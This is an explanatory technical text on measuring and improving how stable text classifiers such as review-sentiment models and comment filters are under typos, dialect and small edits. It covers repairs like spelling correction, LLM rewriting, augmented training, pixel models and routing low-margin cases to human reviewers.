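Suppose a test has 900 reviews in standard English, with 18 flips, and 100 in Singlish, with 12. The overall flip rate is 3.0%, with an interval of 2.1% to 4.3%, which many operators would accept. For the Singlish reviews alone, the rate is 12%, with an interval of 7.0% to 19.8%. The overall rate is correct for the test as a whole, but it greatly understates how often decisions flip for Singlish reviews.

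Real differences between groups can be just as large. Zhao and colleagues found that, averaged over several tasks, a typo rate of 10% lowered the Gemma models' scores by 11.9% in Russian, while their English scores rose slightly.

A total may also not show the direction of the flips. If small changes make a comment filter flag 20 harmless comments and let through 20 abusive ones, all 40 count as flips, but the two kinds of error harm different people. A useful report gives the number of pairs and the flips in each direction for every group that matters to the operator. Small groups need extra texts. With only 20 Singlish reviews and 2 flips, the interval would run from 2.8% to 30.1%, too wide to show whether the group has a problem.

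## Making decisions more stable and checking the repair

Suppose a test shows that typos flip the decision on 4% of a shop's misspelt reviews. The operator can clean up the text before the classifier reads it, train the classifier on different examples, change the form of the model's input, or keep the classifier and send doubtful reviews to people. All of these have drawbacks, which often affect reviews that had no typos.

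Let G be the accuracy a repair gains on the texts with the problem, L the accuracy it loses on the rest, and s the share of texts with the problem. The repair raises overall accuracy only if

s × G > (1 − s) × L, which is the same as s > L / (G + L)

A repair that raises accuracy by 3 percentage points on misspelt reviews and lowers it by 0.4 points on clean ones improves overall accuracy only if more than about 12% of reviews are misspelt. If 10% are misspelt, the repair adds 0.30 points and takes away 0.36, so overall accuracy falls by 0.06 points.

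### Correcting the spelling

A simple spelling corrector looks up each word in a dictionary. If the word isn't there, it lists the dictionary words that differ by one or two letters and picks the most common one or the one that best fits the surrounding words. "Terribel" becomes "terrible", and the classifier gets a token it was trained on. The classifier doesn't need retraining, so the corrector can also correct inputs to a hosted model.

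In the French tests, a corrector that accepted only a few kinds of correction recovered about half the accuracy one model had lost to typos, with almost no net effect on clean text. A less cautious corrector would fix more typos but also change more words the writer intended. The table gives some invented examples.

| Typed | Possible correction | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "sooooo slow" | "so slow" | Emphasis, which can matter on a five-point scale |
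| "I dun like it" | "I done like it" | The Singlish word for "don't", and so the negation |
| "what a moroon" | "what a maroon" | The insult |
| "my Anker died" | "my anchor died" | The name of the brand |

"Moroon" is one letter away from both "moron" and "maroon", so a spelling corrector that only counts letter changes can't determine which one the writer meant. A corrector could also turn a harmless comment into an insult by changing the surname "Moran" to "moron" if the name isn't in its dictionary. And a dictionary lookup never catches "grate" typed for "great", because "grate" is a word.

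An operator can prevent some of this with a list of words to leave alone, such as brand names and common dialect words, and a second list that maps known disguises to the insults they stand for. The operator can also classify both the original and the corrected text, and send the text to a person if the labels differ. This runs the classifier twice, but it catches cases where the corrector changed the decision for the worse. If users are trying to get past the filter, the worst-case search should run on the corrector and classifier together, because an attacker can exploit any disguise that the corrector turns into a harmless word.

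### Rewriting the text with a language model

Instead of correcting single words, a language model can rewrite the whole text. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, tested a method they call LLM-TTA, where TTA stands for test-time augmentation. A language model writes four new versions of the text, the classifier scores the original and all four, and the system averages the five sets of probabilities. (For models that return only a label, it takes a vote.)

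Suppose the classifier assigns the misspelt headphone review a 67% chance of being positive, and its four rewrites chances of 20%, 15%, 30% and 25%. The average of all five is about 31%, so the label becomes negative, which is correct.

The researchers used Stable Beluga 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to rewrite the texts, and they tried two prompts. In the first, they just asked for a paraphrase. In the second, they gave the model 16 unlabeled texts from the classifier's training data and asked it to rewrite the new text as if it were one of them.

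The labelled examples came from Amazon reviews for sentiment and Civil Comments for toxicity. BERT and T5 were fine-tuned on this data, while Falcon was given only 16 labelled examples in its prompt. The table shows their average accuracy on three unfamiliar datasets per task, taken from the BOSS benchmark.

| Task | Classifier | No rewriting (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Rewrites in the training style (%) |
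|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 52.1 | 55.2 | 57.2 |
| Sentiment | T5 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| Sentiment | Falcon | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.8 |
| Toxicity | BERT | 53.9 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Toxicity | T5 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| Toxicity | Falcon | 59.1 | 58.9 | 58.1 |

Rewriting helped both fine-tuned classifiers and made the prompted one slightly worse. Even the best sentiment result, 59.8%, was far below the roughly 90% that all three models reached on Amazon reviews. A cruder method, in which a program replaced random words with likely alternatives, lowered BERT's sentiment accuracy to 51.4%.

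Rewriting familiar text in the training style did not appear to reduce accuracy. BERT's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 90.9% on Amazon reviews and from 88.5% to 91.5% on Civil Comments. However, 92% of those comments are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored higher. On the unfamiliar toxicity sets, O'Brien and colleagues found that these rewrites helped BERT only on the non-toxic comments, so the method may have worked largely by making the classifier flag fewer comments.

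Results on one of the toxicity sets, an adversarial version of Civil Comments in which 82% of the comments are toxic, suggest the same thing. BERT scored about 63% on it with plain paraphrases but only 52% with rewrites in the training style, and this set accounts for nearly all of BERT's gap between the two methods. The prompt for the second method instructs the model to change details if necessary, so the rewrite could soften an insult. An operator who wants fewer false flags might accept that, but it would be a poor way to catch more abuse.

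Four rewrites per text also take time and money, but two gave most of the benefit. The researchers also tried rewriting only the texts on which BERT was uncertain. For sentiment, this meant rewriting 57% of the texts, and it kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained.

An operator should try prompting the language model for the label directly before using rewrites. Stable Beluga scored 71.8% this way on the unfamiliar toxicity sets, higher than any result in the table, though it did worse than BERT on familiar comments and on sentiment. A newer language model would probably make the direct approach more attractive.

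### Training on noisy copies

If the operator can retrain the classifier, the simplest repair is to copy some training reviews, add typos to the copies, keep the labels, and train on both sets. A few dozen complaints with "terribel" would give the misspelling a negative weight of its own.

Training on disguised text worked well in the Korean study of abuse, but the test disguises followed the same rules as the training ones. A classifier trained on five misspellings of "terrible" may not recognize a sixth.

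Adding noisy copies of training examples does not remove shortcuts. If 80 of the 100 training reviews that mention a battery are negative, adding one misspelt copy of each makes it 160 out of 200. The word "battery" is still as strongly associated with negative reviews as before, and the classifier now learns the same association for "batery".

The copies can also create a shortcut. If the operator adds typos only to complaints, perhaps because all the flips that prompted the repair were in complaints, misspelling becomes a sign of a negative review. To avoid this, the copies should have the same mix of labels as the originals, both overall and within each product and group of writers.

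### Training on pairs with opposite labels

To rely less on a shortcut, a classifier needs training examples where the cue appears with a different label. One way to get them is to have people edit training texts just enough to change the correct label. The classifier is then trained on the original and edited texts together, which researchers call counterfactually augmented data.

In the conference talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) uses a four-sentence example from a paper by Joshi and He to show the effect of such pairs. The original training set contains "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). Editors add "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). The table gives the word weights that a very simple classifier learns from each set.

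| Training set | book | movie | good | boring | fascinating | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two original sentences | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Each word's weight is the share of positive sentences that contain it minus the share of negative sentences that do. In the original set, "movie" occurs only in the negative sentence, so it counts against a review as much as "boring" does. The classifier would score "The movie is fascinating" −1 and label it negative. With all four sentences, "book" and "movie" each occur once under both labels, so their weights are zero and the same sentence scores +0.5.

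But the weight of "good" also drops to zero. The editor reversed "The book is good" by adding "not" and left "good" in place, so "good" now occurs equally often under both labels. "The play is good" used to score +1 and now scores 0, which leaves the classifier undecided. Training on the pairs made the classifier ignore everything the editors didn't change, including a word that expresses an opinion.

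A different edit of the same sentence would help. If we add another pair, "The book is good" and "The book is bad", the weight of "good" rises to +0.33, while "book" and "movie" stay at zero.

A modern classifier reads words in combination, so it wouldn't ignore "good" altogether, but the variety of edits matters for larger models too. In the same talk, He reports experiments on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy on a different dataset rose as the pairs covered more kinds of edit. Adding more pairs helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off, probably because editors kept making the same kinds of change.

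Careless editing can also strengthen a shortcut. For that task, 52% of the original examples with a negation word were labeled "contradiction". After editing, the figure was 66%, presumably because adding "not" is the easiest way to make one sentence contradict another. If a shop's editors turn praise into complaints mainly by adding "not", the classifier may classify "not bad at all" as a complaint.

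The remedy depends on whether the cue affects the meaning. A film's title doesn't indicate whether a review is positive, so swapping titles between reviews is a safe way to make the classifier ignore them. The word "not" does affect the meaning, so the classifier needs varied examples to learn how it works with the words around it.

The training data probably already contains some useful counterexamples, such as the 20 positive reviews that mention a battery. For paraphrase recognition, He reports that removing such counterexamples from the main training set lowered accuracy on a difficult test by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for removing random examples. An operator cleaning a dataset should therefore be careful not to remove unusual cases.

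Prompted models can pick up shortcuts from the examples in a prompt. In early tests with GPT-3 on SST-2, punctuation or another irrelevant feature predicted the label of every example, and the model relied on that feature. It relied on it less when the labels were "positive" and "negative" instead of 1 and 0, and when the prompt contained more examples. Those models are now old, but it is easy to check that no irrelevant feature of the examples in a prompt happens to match their labels.

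### Training on varied token splits

Noisy copies change both the letters of a word and the way the tokenizer splits it. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the split. During training, they randomly broke some tokens into smaller ones from the same vocabulary, so "revolution" might reach the model as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". The text and the correct answer stayed the same, and the trained model took no longer to run.

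The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". After ordinary training, it answered 94.0% correctly when the text was split into tokens normally, but 64.2% when the splits were random. After training with about one extra split for every two tokens, it scored 94.8% with the normal split and 0.5 points less with random splits.

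That result is impressive, but the test used the same kind of change as the training. Results on real variations in writing were mixed. Steger and colleagues trained two very small language models from scratch, one with varied splits, and tested both on questions from TokSuite, the set of edited multiple-choice items. All the questions below used the normal split.

| Questions with | Ordinary training (% correct) | Varied splits (% correct) |
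|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 29.3 | 41.5 |
| Historical spelling | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Contractions | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| Abbreviations | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| Colloquial wording | 42.5 | 35.0 |
| All kinds together | 37.5 | 36.2 |

Varied splits helped with altered spellings but hurt with contractions, abbreviations and colloquial wording. The percentages are consistent with sets of about 40 questions each. If so, the gain on keyboard typos is five answers and the loss on contractions is seven, and chance could explain much of the pattern. If the pattern is real, the repair would do a shop more harm than good, since customers surely use contractions far more often than they make keyboard typos.

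Part of the loss may not apply to a fine-tuned classifier, because it only has to read unusual splits, while the small models also had to learn to produce them. This study did not include sentiment or offensive language tasks, so an operator would have to test the method on them. The method also requires control over the tokens, which rules out most hosted models.

### Reading text as an image

Another approach does without tokens. A pixel-based language model draws the text as an image, cuts the image into small patches, and learns during pretraining to fill in hidden patches. A typo changes a few patches and leaves the rest of the word looking much the same.

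In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT. They fine-tuned both on 24,000 clean sentences from SST-2, then used MULTYPO to add realistic typos to the test sentences. The table also includes RoBERTa, a text model related to BERT.

| Typos per 100 words | BERT (% correct) | RoBERTa (% correct) | PIXEL (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 85.5 |
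| 5 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 85.2 |
| 10 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| 20 | 84.2 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| 40 | 73.5 | 86.1 | 82.6 |

At the highest typo rate, BERT lost 18.8 percentage points and PIXEL lost only about 3. The typos broke words into more tokens, which lengthened BERT's input by 30%, but they hardly changed the number of image patches in PIXEL's input.

However, PIXEL is 6.8 points less accurate than BERT on clean text, and it is still behind at 20 typos per 100 words. At 40, it is 9.1 points ahead. By the formula at the start of this section, a shop choosing between the two would do better with PIXEL only if more than 43% of its reviews were misspelt that badly. RoBERTa is more accurate than PIXEL at every typo rate, so a stronger text model would be the better choice here.

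PIXEL is also harder to train. In ten training runs on the same 24,000 sentences, eight scored 86% to 88% on held-out sentences and two scored about 68%, although all ten labelled nearly all the training sentences correctly. An operator therefore has to check every run on held-out text and allow for some failures. With 2,000 labelled sentences, PIXEL averaged 66% and BERT 90%.

Image-based models might be more useful against look-alike characters, which look almost the same on the page but give a tokenizer entirely different input. This is a guess, because Tang and colleagues tested only typing errors.

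### Sending low-margin decisions to people

None of these repairs removes every flip, so some operators will also want people to check the doubtful cases. They can rank the texts by margin, or by distance to the nearest threshold if there are several, and have people label those with the smallest values.

Suppose a test has 1,000 edited texts with 40 flips, and 28 of the flips are among the 250 texts with the smallest margins. People who read those 250 texts would catch 70% of the flips. Reading 250 texts at random would catch about 10 flips, or 25%.

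The reviewers would also read 222 texts whose decisions hadn't flipped. At a minute per text, each flip they catch takes about nine minutes. If the next 250 texts contain 8 more flips, each one takes 31 minutes. The operator can use figures like these to decide where to stop, though some of the decisions that didn't flip will be wrong, and the reviewers can correct those too.

The test should rank the texts by the margin of the edited version, because that is the version a live system receives. The headphone review had a margin of 0.66 with "terrible" spelt correctly but 0.34 with "terribel". A rule that sends any review with a margin below 0.4 to a person would catch the misspelt version, but a cut-off of 0.3 would miss it.

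A fixed cut-off also makes the review workload unpredictable. In the test with Tamil-English posts, the share sent to human review more than doubled. An operator should decide in advance what to do when there are more doubtful texts than reviewers can read, since letting the rest through would remove the protection when it is needed most.

### When confidence stops being a guide

Margin review fails if the classifier is confidently wrong. In the example above, if margins were unrelated to flips, the 250 texts would contain only about 10 of the 40. The operator wouldn't notice from the margins alone, because the missed texts would all look safe.

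A classifier can be as confident about many texts from an unfamiliar source as it is about familiar ones. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers on one set of reviews and tested whether they were less confident on another. For a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, a random Yelp review got a lower top probability than a random IMDB review 76.0% of the time, where 50% would be chance and 100% would be perfect separation.

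The researchers also stored the classifier's internal representation of each training text and measured how far each new text was from its nearest neighbours. In the same comparison, the Yelp review was farther away 97.5% of the time. Distance beat the top probability in all six pairings of IMDB, Yelp and SST-2, scoring between 84.7% and 98.5%.

But when Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines by shuffling words from the same news category, distance distinguished them from real ones only 67.6% of the time, and the top probability did so 59.0% of the time. An unfamiliar text may also be classified correctly. A film classifier may handle most restaurant reviews well, so sending all of them to people could waste a lot of time. An operator could first have people label a sample of the most distant texts to see how many the classifier got wrong.

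Temperature calibration, as in the French study, doesn't solve this problem, because with two labels it doesn't change how texts rank by margin.

The simplest safeguard is to have people label a small random sample of high-margin texts. Suppose they normally disagree with the classifier on 2% of these texts. A sample of 50 then has a 36% chance of containing no disagreements. If the true rate rises to 10%, that chance falls to 0.5%, and the sample will contain five disagreements on average. A weekly sample of 50 would therefore reveal a serious failure quickly, but a rise from 2% to 3% could go unnoticed for months.

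### Testing the repaired classifier

A repair nearly always looks good on the edits that prompted it, so the operator should set aside some kinds of edit for testing before starting. Suppose the shop trains its classifier on reviews with swapped letters. The table shows invented results for 1,000 texts or pairs of each kind.

| Test | What the shop counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters, as in the repair | Flips | 40 | 12 |
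| Missing letters | Flips | 42 | 30 |
| Casual rewriting | Flips | 77 | 79 |
| Singlish versions | Flips | 98 | 121 |
| Reversed opinions | Decisions that wrongly stay the same | 60 | 95 |
| Clean reviews | Errors | 80 | 84 |

The repair cut flips from swapped letters by 70% but those from missing letters by only 29%, and it did not reduce flips from casual rewriting. The classifier also became less sensitive to real changes in meaning, possibly because it learned to ignore small differences between words, including the one between "now" and "not". Testing only swapped letters would have made the repair look successful.

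The four extra errors on clean reviews could easily be chance, but they may also be the net result of many labels changing from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The shop should therefore compare the old and new labels on the same reviews and read the reviews whose labels changed.

A test should report results separately for each group of writers, because here the results got worse for Singlish reviews while the average over the two kinds of typo improved. If the shop makes a similar table for a comment filter, it should also report missed abuse and false flags separately, because a repair like LLM-TTA can improve one without the other.

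If the operator responds by adding Singlish reviews to the training data, the next test needs Singlish reviews that weren't used in training. Otherwise the classifier may score well only because it has memorized the test reviews.

### When to test again

A passing result applies to one classifier and one stream of texts. The table lists changes that should prompt a new test.

| Change | What to do |
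|---|---|
| The provider updates the model, or the operator updates the software that runs it | Repeat the whole test, including two runs on the unedited texts |
| Someone rewords the prompt or renames the labels | Repeat the whole test |
| The shop adds a product, country or source of reviews | Label a new sample, then test the edits that are common in it |
| The labelling rules change | Relabel the test texts first, then repeat the test |
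| The operator updates a comment filter | Sample new comments, including those the filter lets through |
| More texts than usual go to review, or people disagree more often with high-margin decisions | Compare recent texts with the training texts and label a sample |

The last condition needs a numerical threshold to separate a real rise from chance variation. If 25% of a shop's 7,000 weekly reviews normally go to a person, chance alone will usually move that share by about half a percentage point, so a week at 30% is a clear reason to test again. Slang and typing habits can change too slowly to meet any of these conditions, so the shop should also repeat the test at fixed intervals, such as every three months, with newly collected reviews.
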